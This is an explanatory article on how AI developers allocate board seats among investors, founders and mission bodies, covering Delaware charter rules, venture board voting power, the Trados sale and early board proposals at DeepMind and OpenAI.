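# How AI developers divide board seats between investors, founders and mission bodies

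## How a company's charter decides who elects each director

A board of directors has legal authority over a company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the company's largest decisions. In most companies the shareholders elect the directors, so anyone with enough votes can control the company through its board. Several developers of advanced AI have changed that arrangement by giving seats to a mission body, which is a trust, nonprofit or foundation with power over a company to protect a stated public purpose. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the mission body is a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, it is a nonprofit foundation. At other AI developers, investors or founders choose the board.

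Who elects each director depends mostly on the company's charter (formally the certificate of incorporation), the founding document that creates its classes of stock and sets their rights. American companies can choose which state's company law applies to them. Many, including Anthropic, choose Delaware, so it makes sense to start with Delaware's rules.

### What the board decides

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs the people who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. In practice, executives run the business day to day. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) uses a list from the startup investor Y Combinator to describe what a startup's board does. The board hires and fires senior managers, approves budgets, pay and stock options, and advises on long-term choices such as a sale of the company.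 Executives would normally decide when to launch a product or how large a research team should be, unless the directors had asked to make those decisions.

The board's greatest power is its authority over the company's executives, but it depends on them for most of what it knows. Directors may rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. This rule protects a director who trusted a bad report, and it also lets a board lawfully make many decisions based on the executives' account of the facts.

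Directors normally have one vote each. A valid meeting requires a quorum, which is a majority of the full board, and a motion passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it. On a board of five, three directors can hold a meeting and two of them can pass a motion. The board can also delegate most of its powers to a committee of as few as one director.

### How stockholders elect and remove directors

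Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, shareholders elect directors each year, and the candidates with the most votes win. Each share carries one vote for each open seat, so a holder of 51% of the votes can fill the whole board and leave a holder of the other 49% with no directors.

A charter can weaken this result with cumulative voting, which lets stockholders put all their votes on one or two candidates. It can also strengthen the result by giving some shares more votes than others. Founders often keep these supervoting shares so they can sell most of a company and still control it. Kenneth Moelis, founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company, had voting control when it went public because his partnership held Class B shares with extra votes, according to Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis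 Stockholder-Agreement Dispute*. All stockholders still vote for the same seats, whether or not their shares carry extra votes.

Stockholders who hold a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove a director without giving a reason. The main exception is a staggered board, on which directors' terms end in different years. Stockholders can remove a director from a staggered board only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise.

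### Seats that belong to one class of stock

A class of stock is a group of shares with the same rights. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows a class to have full, limited or no voting rights, and allows its holders to have special rights. One of those rights is the power to elect particular directors. If the charter reserves two seats for Class B, only Class B holders vote for those seats, and only they can remove the directors in them without cause.

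Venture investors are the most familiar users of this device. They usually buy preferred stock, which puts them ahead of other shareholders when the company pays dividends or divides the proceeds of a sale. Fan and Nguyen describe a board seat as a concrete way for these investors to reduce the risk of their investment.

A mission body can use the same device with almost no financial interest in the company. The leading precedent is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), which arose from a dispute between two families over the grocery company Giant Food. The families owned equal amounts of voting stock, and each elected two of the four directors. To avoid deadlock, they amended the charter in 1949 to create a third class of stock, consisting of one share with a face value of $10. Its holder could elect a fifth director but received no dividends, and would get back only the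 $10 if the company closed. The share went to the company's lawyer, Joseph Danzansky, who elected himself. For fourteen years he had no tie to break. Then in October 1964 the board voted three to two to make him president, with both of the Lehrman family's directors opposed, and Jacob Lehrman sued.

The court rejected Lehrman's argument that a share with a vote and no real ownership behind it was illegal. Delaware law permits stock with only voting rights, just as it permits stock with only property rights, and the court gave no legal weight to the fact that there was a single share worth $10. It also accepted that stockholders may create a tie-breaking seat in the charter. Venture-backed companies often fill such a seat with an independent director whom both sides accept. The appeal did not settle whether Danzansky had behaved properly in becoming president. The decision supports the validity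 of a mission body's shares, but the case is also a warning, because the holder of a nearly worthless share ended up with the deciding vote on who ran the company.

Class rights can also depend on outside events if the charter clearly states how, so a class can gain board seats over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes such an arrangement, which they helped design as Anthropic's lawyers.

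A company cannot easily change the rights in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, the board normally must first adopt a resolution proposing the amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it. If the amendment would harm the special rights of one class, a majority of that class must also approve it. The charter's drafters can set a higher threshold, which the company can then repeal only by the same higher vote.

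Courts may still look at why a class right exists. In *Johnston v. Pedersen* (2011), directors had issued preferred stock with a separate class vote on replacing them. They honestly believed that they were helping the company, but the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, found that they had designed the stock to stop a rival group from winning control. The court refused to give the class vote effect.

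### Bylaws and private promises

Bylaws, a company's internal rules on matters such as meetings and officers, can also affect who sits on the board. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, they may not contradict the charter. They matter here mainly because they set the number of directors when the charter does not. A class of stock with the right to elect three directors has a majority on a five-seat board, but loses it if someone enlarges the board to nine. A careful drafter therefore fixes the board's size in the charter or gives the class a majority whatever the size.

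The other document is a voting agreement, in which stockholders promise one another in writing how they will vote their shares, for example to support whomever the largest investor nominates. The result can look the same as a reserved seat for years, until somebody changes their mind. Stockholders outside a class have no vote on that class's seat, but parties to a voting agreement do have a vote and can break their promise. The disappointed party then has to go to court, and can ordinarily enforce the agreement only against people who are bound by it.

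Sometimes the company itself signs an agreement with a powerful stockholder. Moelis & Company did so with its founder, and in 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down several of the terms because they took away authority that belonged to the board. Delaware's legislature authorized such contracts less than six months later, as Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* explains. In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court reversed the ruling. According to Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, the court reasoned that the contract was open to challenge but not automatically void, because the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, and that the pension fund behind the lawsuit had waited too long, nine years, to sue. The limits on such contracts matter more for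 vetoes than for seats, but the dispute is a good argument for putting rights to board seats in the charter.

### Five seats and three owners

An invented company, Alder, shows how much control of a company can differ from ownership. Investors hold 70 million shares, the founders and staff hold 30 million, and a mission trust holds 100 shares. All five board seats are up for election at once. The table shows how many directors each group can elect under four different charters.

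| Rule in the charter | Investors | Founders and staff | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| One vote per share, cumulative voting | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten votes per founder or staff share | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Reserved seats: one, one and three | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Under cumulative voting, each share carries five votes, one for each seat. The investors have 350 million votes and can put 87.5 million behind each of four candidates. The founders and staff have 150 million, so they can elect one director but not two. Under the supervoting charter, the founders and staff have 300 million votes to the investors' 70 million, so they win every seat with 30% of the shares.

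With reserved seats, the investors own 70% of Alder and elect one of its five directors, while the trust elects three with about a millionth of the shares. The investors cannot remove the trust's directors without cause, because only the trust votes on that. They have more than enough shares to win the general vote on a charter amendment, but the amendment has to start with the board, where the trust's directors can defeat it three to two. It would also need the consent of the trust's own class of shares.

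The trust's three directors cannot rewrite the charter to take the remaining seats, because the investors would vote that down. If one of the three misses a meeting, a motion can fail on a two-to-two vote. If one resigns, the other two can choose a replacement unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, but the trust has no majority until the seat is filled.

Counting seats can be misleading even when the board is full, because Delaware lets a charter give some directors more votes than others. If the founders' director at Alder had five votes and the other four directors had one each, the founders' director could outvote the rest of the board five to four. A casting vote is a milder version, an extra vote that a director can use only to break a tie.

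Investors who want to follow a board's work without joining it may ask for an observer, who attends meetings and receives board papers but cannot vote. Under Delaware law, a director may inspect the company's books for any purpose reasonably related to the director's role. The observer role carries no such right, so an observer depends on what the company has agreed to share. Observers can still argue their views at meetings, and what they learn there may be very useful to an investor.

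### Whom a director serves

The count at Alder depends on the trust's three directors voting together. The law does not require directors elected by the same holder to do so, though it is convenient to count them as a bloc. All directors owe legal duties of loyalty and care, called fiduciary duties, to the company and its stockholders as a whole.

The Court of Chancery applied this rule in April 2026 in *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco*. Holders of Class A preferred stock were challenging a financing plan that they regarded as forced on them, according to *Fiduciary Duties* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog. They argued that the director their class appointed had to act in the class's best interest and vote against deals that would harm it. The court answered that Delaware does not generally recognize "constituency directors". The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) writes that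 each director must promote the value of the corporation for all of its stockholders, whoever had the right to appoint that director.

The difference matters most when one group of holders gains from a deal and another gets nothing. The software company Trados was sold for $60 million in 2005. According to the Court of Chancery's 2013 opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, managers received the first $7.8 million under a bonus plan, the preferred stockholders received $52.2 million, and the common stockholders received nothing. Without the bonus plan, the common stockholders would have received $2.1 million. The court reviewed the sale on the basis that directors must maximize the company's value for its residual claimants, the holders who are paid last. It found the sale fair because the common stock had been worth nothing beforehand.

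The holder of a right to elect directors can choose who they are, but cannot lawfully order them to put its interests first. This is still a considerable power, because a trust can pick directors who already care about its mission and replace them if they disappoint it. In an ordinary company, though, those directors would have a duty to increase the company's value for its stockholders, which would make it harder to choose safety when it was expensive. They could defend caution as good for the business in the long run, but would have more trouble defending it as a good thing that the stockholders should simply pay for.

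### The public benefit corporation

Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) eases this difficulty. A PBC is a for-profit company that names one or more public benefits in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by what the company does, and the stated public benefit. Every director has this duty, whether elected by investors or by a mission body.

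The statute does not rank the three interests, and it leaves directors wide discretion. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed, free of personal conflicts, and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Two boards could reach opposite decisions about releasing the same AI model and both satisfy that test. The PBC form therefore does much more to protect directors who choose to give up profit for the mission than to compel reluctant ones to do so. Who elects the directors matters more in a PBC because more of the outcome depends on their judgment.

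Enforcement is also narrow. At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the outstanding shares can sue over the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. For a company worth $500 billion, listing would cut the minimum stake from $10 billion to $2 million. Even a winning plaintiff might collect no damages, because a charter can exempt directors from paying damages for balancing failures that involved no conflict of interest. Members of the public have no claim under the balancing duty, even if the charter names their welfare as the company's purpose.

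## Venture-backed boards and the jointly chosen independent director

A venture-backed company usually has two groups of owners who both expect a say in running it. The founders and staff hold common stock, and the venture capital (VC) investors hold preferred stock. Each group usually fills some board seats itself, and the two jointly choose at least one independent director, who can cast the deciding vote when they disagree.

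### The wording of the bargain

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture investors, publishes model contracts for startups to adapt. In the sample terms of NVCA's *Amended and Restated Voting Agreement* (2025), the charter lets preferred stockholders elect one director and common stockholders elect two. Both groups vote together for any remaining seats.

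The voting agreement then determines who fills each seat. A named investor chooses the preferred stockholders' director as long as it keeps a minimum stake. Founders and other large common stockholders who still work for the company choose one of the common directors, and the chief executive takes the other common seat. The last seat goes to a "Mutual Director", who must have no affiliation with the company or any investor. All the other sitting directors must agree on this person. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Supreme Court Interprets Private Company Voting Agreement* describes an older version of the form, which instead required separate majorities of shares to accept the independent directors.

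The founders can lose the chief executive's board seat because the board appoints the chief executive. If the directors replace a founder in that job, the stockholders have promised to remove the founder from the seat and elect the successor. Replacing the chief executive can therefore also shift the balance of votes on a closely divided board.

The jointly chosen director holds the seat most likely to decide a dispute. Under the charter, common and preferred stockholders vote together to fill it, so the group with more votes could choose the director alone. Only the voting agreement, a separate contract, obliges them to elect someone both sides have accepted.

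### Two, two and one

A common arrangement has five seats: two for founders or executives, two for investors and one for the jointly chosen independent director. If everyone attends, a motion needs three votes to pass. The independent decides the outcome only when the founders and investors disagree, because together they have four votes. If the independent attends but abstains in a disagreement, the vote ties at two to two and the motion fails, which helps the side that opposes the change.

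The Shapley-Shubik index, named after the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, measures this kind of power. It assumes that the blocs on a board join in support of a motion one at a time. The bloc whose votes first bring the total to a majority casts the deciding vote. A bloc's index is the share of all possible voting orders in which it casts that vote.

Three blocs can vote in six orders. On a 2-2-1 board, the first bloc to vote never has the three votes needed for a majority, and the second always brings the total to at least three, which makes the second bloc decisive. Each bloc votes second in two of the six orders, so each is decisive a third of the time, even though the independent has one seat and the other blocs have two each.

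On a 4-2-1 board, the bloc of four has a majority of the seven seats. It casts the deciding vote whatever the voting order, so it scores 1. The other three directors can argue and advise but cannot change the result while the four vote together.

| Seats: investors, founders, independent | Votes needed | Investors' index | Founders' index | Independent's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | no seat |
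| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the 3-2-1 board, the extra seat lets the investors block any motion, and they can pass one with the support of either the founders or the independent. The founders' two seats give them no more power than the independent has with one.

The index treats every order of voting as equally likely, so it leaves out who tends to agree with whom. On a 2-2-1 board, the investors' score of one third therefore depends on the independent being neutral. If the independent always votes with the investors, the board is in effect split three to two and the investors' index is 1.

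### Why both sides might want a tie-breaker

*Independent Directors and Board Control in Venture Finance* (Broughman, 2008) offers an explanation for why founders and investors, with money and careers at stake, let an outsider decide their disputes. It uses a mathematical model of a board with one founder, one investor and one independent director. The company must choose a course of action after the investor has put in the money. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the founder also cares about private benefits that nobody else can receive, such as the satisfaction of running the company.

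An investor with full control would ignore the founder's private benefits, while a founder with full control might leave the investor with too small a return to justify investing. When an independent director holds the tie-breaking vote, the founder and investor each make a proposal and the director picks one. If both know what the director wants, each has a reason to propose exactly that, since a more extreme proposal would lose to a more moderate one.

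Suppose the possible decisions lie on a line from 0, the founder's favorite, to 1, the investor's favorite, and the best decision for the two together is at one half. If both sides know that the independent favors one half, both will propose it. Broughman also considered a case in which neither side can predict the independent's preference, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. The founder then proposes one quarter and the investor three quarters, because each will risk losing a little more often to get a better result when it wins. Each can expect a payoff of 11/16, compared with 12/16 if they had settled on the middle, but their proposals are still much closer together than the decisions each would make alone.

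The model also implies that founders should keep control while they need little money, share it through an independent director when they need more, and give it up when investors would not otherwise invest. Sharing control can work even if the independent is not perfectly neutral. But in the model, the independent's preference determines the board's decision, so bias toward the investor can leave the company with a worse decision than it would have had under a neutral director.

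### What studies of startup boards have found

Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg (2003) studied more than 200 rounds of venture financing. According to Broughman, they found that investors controlled the board in 25% of cases, founders in 14%, and neither in the remaining 61%, where independent directors held the deciding vote or votes. Broughman's *The Role of Independent Directors in Startup Firms* (2010) added evidence from a small sample of 54 Silicon Valley startups on how founders and investors find an unbiased director.

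In a much larger study, *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) tracked the boards of 7,780 American startups financed between 2002 and 2017. They matched a commercial database with Form D filings, which companies make to federal regulators when they raise private capital and which list their directors. They then checked the remaining directors by hand to classify each as an executive, an investor or an independent.

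They found that control usually moves from founders to investors, often after a stage in which neither side has a majority and the independent director can break ties. After the first round of venture financing, the median board had two executives and one investor. Executives controlled 48% of boards, investors controlled 20%, and neither side controlled the other 32%. After the second round, the median board was the 2-2-1 board described above, and boards that neither side controlled were the most common, at 36%. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards.

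The year-to-year changes follow the same path. When executives lost control of a board, control became shared 71% of the time. When shared control ended, investors took over 85% of the time. Once investors had control, they kept it into the next year 89% of the time.

These figures are not directly comparable with Kaplan and Strömberg's. The studies cover different companies and years, and Ewens and Malenko count a side as controlling the board if it has exactly half the seats and the other side has fewer. By that rule, investors control a 3-2-1 board, although they need one more vote to pass a motion. Their shared category also includes some evenly split boards with no independent director. Because the sample depends on Form D filings, it has a smaller share of Californian startups than the industry as a whole, which matters a little here because many AI developers are Californian.

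Investors' growing ownership explains only part of the shift. Bargaining power also seems to matter, since founders who need less of the investors' money can apparently keep more control of the board. After Amazon launched its cloud computing service in 2006, many internet startups no longer had to buy expensive hardware before they could begin. Ewens and Malenko compared first-round boards in the industries that benefited most with boards in other industries, before and after the launch. In the affected industries, founder control became 6.7 percentage points more likely and investor control 7.3 points less likely.

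Other results support the idea that independents serve to settle disputes. Ewens and Malenko identified the quarter of investors who had most often replaced chief executives at their other companies. When one of them invested in a startup's first round, the board was 19% more likely to have an independent with the deciding vote. The board was less likely to have one if the investors had previously backed the same founder or chief executive. These are correlations, and investors who often replace executives may differ in other ways, though the first result held when the study controlled for investors' experience.

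The independent director's role also changes over time. Directors who join early are more often former founders and less often have past ties to either side. Those who join late have more experience as senior executives or on public company boards. Investors often have control by then, so these later directors probably contribute mainly advice. An independent director can remain on the board for years after their vote stops being decisive.

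### What happened at Trados

The 2005 sale of Trados shows that a board can look balanced and still strongly favor one side. The preferred stockholders and managers received all the proceeds, and the common stockholders received nothing. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair* (2013), this split was common in sales of venture-backed companies.

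Preferred stockholders can have good reason to favor such a sale even when waiting would be worth more to the common stockholders. In *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (2013), Vice Chancellor Laster borrowed an example from Broughman and the law professor Jesse Fried. A startup has an even chance of being worth $90 million or nothing within a year, and its preferred stockholders are entitled to the first $50 million. If a buyer offers $45 million today, the preferred stockholders get all of it. If the company waits, they can expect $25 million on average and the common stockholders $20 million. Both choices are worth $45 million in total, but the sale shifts the common stockholders' expected $20 million to the preferred stockholders.

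Investors designated five of Trados's seven directors. Three of these represented investment firms that owned preferred stock, and two were outsiders. The other two directors were executives. Treating the investor representatives, outsiders and executives as three separate blocs would therefore be misleading. Each bloc would score one third on the Shapley-Shubik index, because none had the four votes needed for a majority but any two together did.

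One of the outsiders, Joseph Prang, owed his seat to the venture firm Sequoia. He had about $300,000 in Sequoia's funds and ran another company that Sequoia had backed, where the Sequoia partner from Trados's board was also a director. He also received $220,633 from the sale through his own preferred stock. Laster found that Prang was neither independent nor disinterested, but added that he might well have decided otherwise about the Sequoia relationship if Prang had testified more candidly. The plaintiff did not challenge the other outsider.

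The two executives had personal reasons to support a sale, although they might have been expected to defend the common stock, especially Jochen Hummel, a co-founder. In 2004 the board had dismissed the previous chief executive, and the Sequoia partner told his colleagues that the replacement's task was to make the company grow profitably or sell it. The directors then approved a bonus plan that paid managers for completing a sale even if the common stockholders got nothing. The new chief executive, Joseph Campbell, received $2.34 million. Hummel complained about some of the conditions on his bonus, and his share of the plan rose from 12% to 14%, or about $1.1 million. Two days later the finance chief described him as "obviously a lock" to vote for the deal.

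Laster concluded that six of the seven directors were not disinterested and independent. The defendants therefore had to meet Delaware's most demanding test by proving that the sale was entirely fair. They won despite an unfair process because the common stock was already worthless before the sale. The law required the directors to justify themselves in court years later, but it did not give the common stockholders a neutral vote when the decision was made.

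### Is the independent really neutral?

Prang was an investor's nominee, so his case does not directly test the position of an independent director whom both sides accepted. Broughman found that startup contracts typically require founders and investors to approve such a director separately or unanimously. Each side can therefore reject an obvious ally of the other. But someone still has to suggest candidates, and Fried and his fellow law professor Mira Ganor, whose work Laster quotes, argue that investors choose many outside directors because they know more candidates. A founder who can only reject candidates may eventually accept someone the investors know much better than the founder does.

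Removal rules can strengthen or weaken an independent director's independence. Under NVCA's sample terms, all the other directors must agree on the Mutual Director, but a majority of them can have that person removed. On a board with two investors, two founders and one Mutual Director, removal takes three of the other four votes, so neither side can do it alone. On a board with two investors, one founder and one Mutual Director, the two investors could remove the Mutual Director and then outvote the founder two to one. The founder could refuse every replacement, but that would only prolong the disadvantage. A Mutual Director on such a board has a clear reason to avoid upsetting the investors.

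The hope of future work may also bias independent directors toward investors. Investors sit on many boards and can recommend a cooperative director for other seats, while most founders have much less to offer. Ewens and Malenko doubt that this matters much, because the average independent director in their data held only 1.16 board seats over a career. That is fairly good evidence against the idea that many directors make a living from investors' recommendations. It is weaker evidence about what directors hope for, and it doesn't cover other favors, such as Sequoia's backing for the company that Prang ran.

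Ewens and Malenko also searched for independent directors' past professional ties to investors and entrepreneurs through investments, boards and jobs in the venture industry. About 20% of independents had such a tie after the first financing round, rising to 30% by the fourth. Nearly all the ties were to investors, and only 1% of independents had one to the entrepreneurs. When Ewens and Malenko counted connected directors as allies, they reclassified 10% to 13% of the boards with shared control as investor-controlled and 1% to 3% as founder-controlled. Most independents therefore look reasonably neutral on this measure, but any lean is usually toward the investors.

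### When one side is a mission body

If a mission body takes the founders' two seats on a 2-2-1 board, each bloc still scores one third, but a neutral fifth director becomes harder to find. Founders and investors often disagree about when to sell or who should be in charge, but both usually gain if the company becomes more valuable. Startups normally pay independent directors in common stock, which gives them a stake in that value. In a dispute over whether to delay a profitable AI model for safety reasons, that stock would give the independent director a reason to side with the investors. A fixed fee would reduce this problem, but the director might still hope for future work, which investors are more likely to be able to offer.

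In Broughman's model, an investor can sometimes pay a founder to accept a better plan. This is harder with trustees who have no financial stake, because they have no personal loss for investors to cover and should not accept payment for giving up the mission. That protects a mission body's directors from the kind of bonus that helped win over Hummel, at least if the company does not give them stock or bonuses. It also removes one way of settling a dispute before a vote. Broughman notes that a tie-breaker becomes more useful when such deals are costly or unavailable. The choice of tie-breaker would also matter more.

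The law gives this director little guidance, even in a public benefit corporation, because the statute does not rank the interests that directors must balance. Each side would therefore have a strong reason to hold out for a candidate whose views it liked, and a long vacancy would leave the board tied two to two. The tie would help the mission body if it wanted to stop a release that needed the board's approval, but it would help the investors if the mission body wanted to make the company adopt a costly safeguard.

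A mission body would also struggle to keep its seats through repeated rounds of financing. Startups usually renegotiate board seats when they raise money, and evidence from cloud computing suggests that the side supplying scarce capital gains power on the board. A trust that supplies no capital cannot bargain by threatening to withhold it, so its best protection is a charter right that the company cannot change without the trust's consent.

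Ewens and Malenko suggest that mediating directors could be important in other companies whose large shareholders have conflicting interests, but their data covers only founders and investors. For now, the case for using such a director alongside a mission body is mostly theoretical. DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, once proposed a three-way board, which would have given independent directors the deciding vote whenever the other two groups disagreed. Anthropic has had a director elected by investors, but its trust can elect a majority of the board, so the trust does not need a tie-breaking vote if the directors it elects vote together.

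## Early proposals to divide board seats at DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind and OpenAI both considered dividing board seats to settle who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Neither plan took effect. DeepMind's founders wanted more independence from Google, which had bought their laboratory in 2014. OpenAI's founders started a nonprofit in December 2015, partly because they did not want Google to build AGI first. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had made that argument to Elon Musk in a May 2015 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

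### DeepMind's talks with Google

Google paid more than $500 million for DeepMind, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). The founders also obtained an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which an ethics board would control any AGI that DeepMind built, according to 9to5Google, which drew on The Economist's magazine *1843*. This contract formally gave the board a large power, but only over one technology. Google still owned the company and could decide who ran it and how much it spent.

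DeepMind's founders spent years trying to negotiate a more independent legal form. Most of what the public learned about the talks in 2021 came from one Wall Street Journal article by Parmy Olson, which relied on people familiar with the plans. Other outlets repeated its account, so their agreement adds little evidence. According to The Verge Today's summary, the founders suggested a nonprofit legal structure because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Singh mentions a partial spin-out as another option.

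Google ended the talks in late April 2021, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff on a video call, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). Google had reportedly put a great deal of money into DeepMind, which was still unprofitable, and saw no sense in giving it a nonprofit's structure. Fudzilla presumed that Google also wanted to keep control of the technology, a reasonable guess since Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI the key to the company's future. The two reasons are hard to separate, because a company that expects to profit from research will usually want a say in how people use it.

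### How a three-way board would have voted

DeepMind reportedly planned to split the board among its own people, Google and independents. Suppose each group had three of nine seats and a motion needed five votes. Each group, voting as a bloc, would score one third on the voting index. If DeepMind's directors wanted to delay a model for safety reasons and Google's directors wanted to put it into products, either side would need votes from two of the three independents to win.

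It is unclear who would have chosen the independents, which matters more than their number. If Google, as DeepMind's owner, could elect and remove them, it would in effect have had six of the nine votes. If both sides had to accept every candidate, either could have kept the seats empty and left the board tied three to three. If the independents chose their own successors, both sides would have lost influence over those seats as the first appointees left. A nonprofit structure could have helped protect the independents from removal, because a nonprofit usually has no shareholders who can vote its directors out.

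Google would still have had leverage outside the boardroom, because DeepMind needed Google's money and probably its computers. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics processors from Google Brain, another Google laboratory, for its Go-playing program AlphaGo. The figure is a competitor's estimate, but the general point about Google's leverage is sound. If independent directors had blocked a release, DeepMind might have had trouble paying for its next experiment.

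DeepMind ended up with much less. Singh reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review its work, so Google's members could outvote DeepMind's without anyone else's support. DeepMind's autonomy has since depended on how Google chooses to organize itself. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to take a new role as chair. Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of both frontier research and the Gemini app team, reporting to Pichai (*The next chapter of our AI momentum*). *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) describes staff fears that the firewall between DeepMind and Google is breaking down, which Google disputes.

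### The seats Musk proposed at OpenAI

OpenAI's early plans are much better documented than DeepMind's, because Musk's lawsuit against the company made many old messages public. OpenAI (2024) published those most relevant to board seats. They were written during the negotiations, but OpenAI selected them, redacted parts of them and used them to argue its case.

The earliest proposal came in November 2015, when Altman suggested a nonprofit board of five. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on it and elect two outsiders by majority vote, so any two of the three could have chosen the outsiders. Altman also wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, so no founder could have approved such a release alone. Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be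 better.

By summer 2017 OpenAI's founders believed they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they began to plan a for-profit company. On September 4 Greg Brockman, one of the four founders in the talks, discussed the terms by text message with Shivon Zilis, a liaison with Musk. As they understood the proposal, Musk would always have three seats or 25% of the board, whichever was more. They expected the board to grow to at least seven members soon. On a board of seven, Musk would have had three votes, and the other four members could have outvoted him.

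In an email to Sutskever on September 13, Musk proposed that the holders of the first preferred stock appoint four directors, "not three". He would own a large majority of that stock. Common stockholders would elect three directors, initially Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The fourth seat would give Musk a majority of the seven-member board instead of a minority. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he did not expect to fill his four seats at once.

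Musk also wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the shares. Zilis described him as "fairly non-negotiable" on a stake between 50% and 60%. With four votes out of seven, he could have used the board to propose a charter change and then approved it as the majority shareholder. The common stockholders could have protected their three seats only if the charter made those seats a class right. Musk's email left out Altman's rule that the board must consent to dangerous releases. Without it, Musk, as chief executive, would have made many safety decisions before any director voted.

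### How Musk expected his majority to shrink

Musk wrote that his initial control would "change quickly". His rough target was a board of 12, or probably 16 if it was going to decide the fate of the world. The new directors would be independents and people attached to new lead investors or allies. The table shows how the votes would have changed if everyone attended, Musk's four directors voted as one bloc, and the other three founders voted as another.

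| Total seats | Musk, founders, newcomers | Votes needed | Extra votes Musk needs | Newcomers the founders need to outvote Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4, 3, 0 | 4 | none | impossible |
| 8 | 4, 3, 1 | 5 | 1 | impossible |
| 9 | 4, 3, 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 4, 3, 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 16 | 4, 3, 9 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

On the seven-seat board, the three founders could not delay a model that Musk wanted to release, or release one that he wanted to hold back. Adding one member would have ended Musk's majority, but the founders still could not have outvoted him, because the new member's vote could only bring them to a four-four tie. Musk noted that on a 16-seat board, he and the founders would have seven votes combined, and he would have a quarter of all votes, his minimum "comfort level". The nine other members could then have outvoted Musk and the founders together. Musk accepted this, writing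 that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had asked to join was truly against them.

The weak point in Musk's terms was the rule for adding directors, which required all but one of the existing directors to agree to each new one. On a board of seven, any two directors could therefore reject a candidate. Musk's four directors could have rejected every candidate and kept their majority indefinitely. Two of the founders could also have blocked candidates, but doing so would have kept them in the minority. The other directors could not have outvoted Musk's four until the board had nine members, and at least three of his four would have had to approve each of the two additions.

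The same rule also required all but one of the other directors to agree before a director could be removed. This would have made an independent director far more secure than the Mutual Director in the NVCA's sample terms, whom a majority of the other directors can remove. Musk could have kept critics off the board, but he would have found it very hard to remove one who had already joined.

He doubted that any of this would matter much because, in his experience, good boards were reasonable and almost never had a serious fight in which one vote was decisive. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, which tested that view.

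### What the trial added

Musk defended the plan in similar terms when his case reached a jury in 2026. According to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, he repeatedly testified that he first sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats, but that growth would have diluted his control. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes a board of 12, with four seats for Musk and one for each of the other founders. Both versions fit the September 2017 email, which described one plan at different stages.

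Altman, by contrast, testified that Musk had offered only a vague promise to reduce his ownership over time (Quartz, 2026). He also testified that he believed Musk wanted long-term control and would have had it under the structure Musk proposed.

The email partly supports each man. Musk had written down target board sizes nine years before the trial, so he did not invent the dilution for it. But he gave no deadline, and his own appointees could have stopped the process. Selling new shares would have reduced his percentage of the stock, but he could still have kept the right to appoint four directors.

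The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The central accusation was that Altman and others had betrayed a charity's mission by turning toward profit, so the verdict does not settle whether Musk would have given up his majority.

### Why Sutskever and Brockman objected

Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. On September 20, 2017, they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had realized the day before that doing so would be a mistake. They had not raised their concerns earlier for fear of damaging the relationship.

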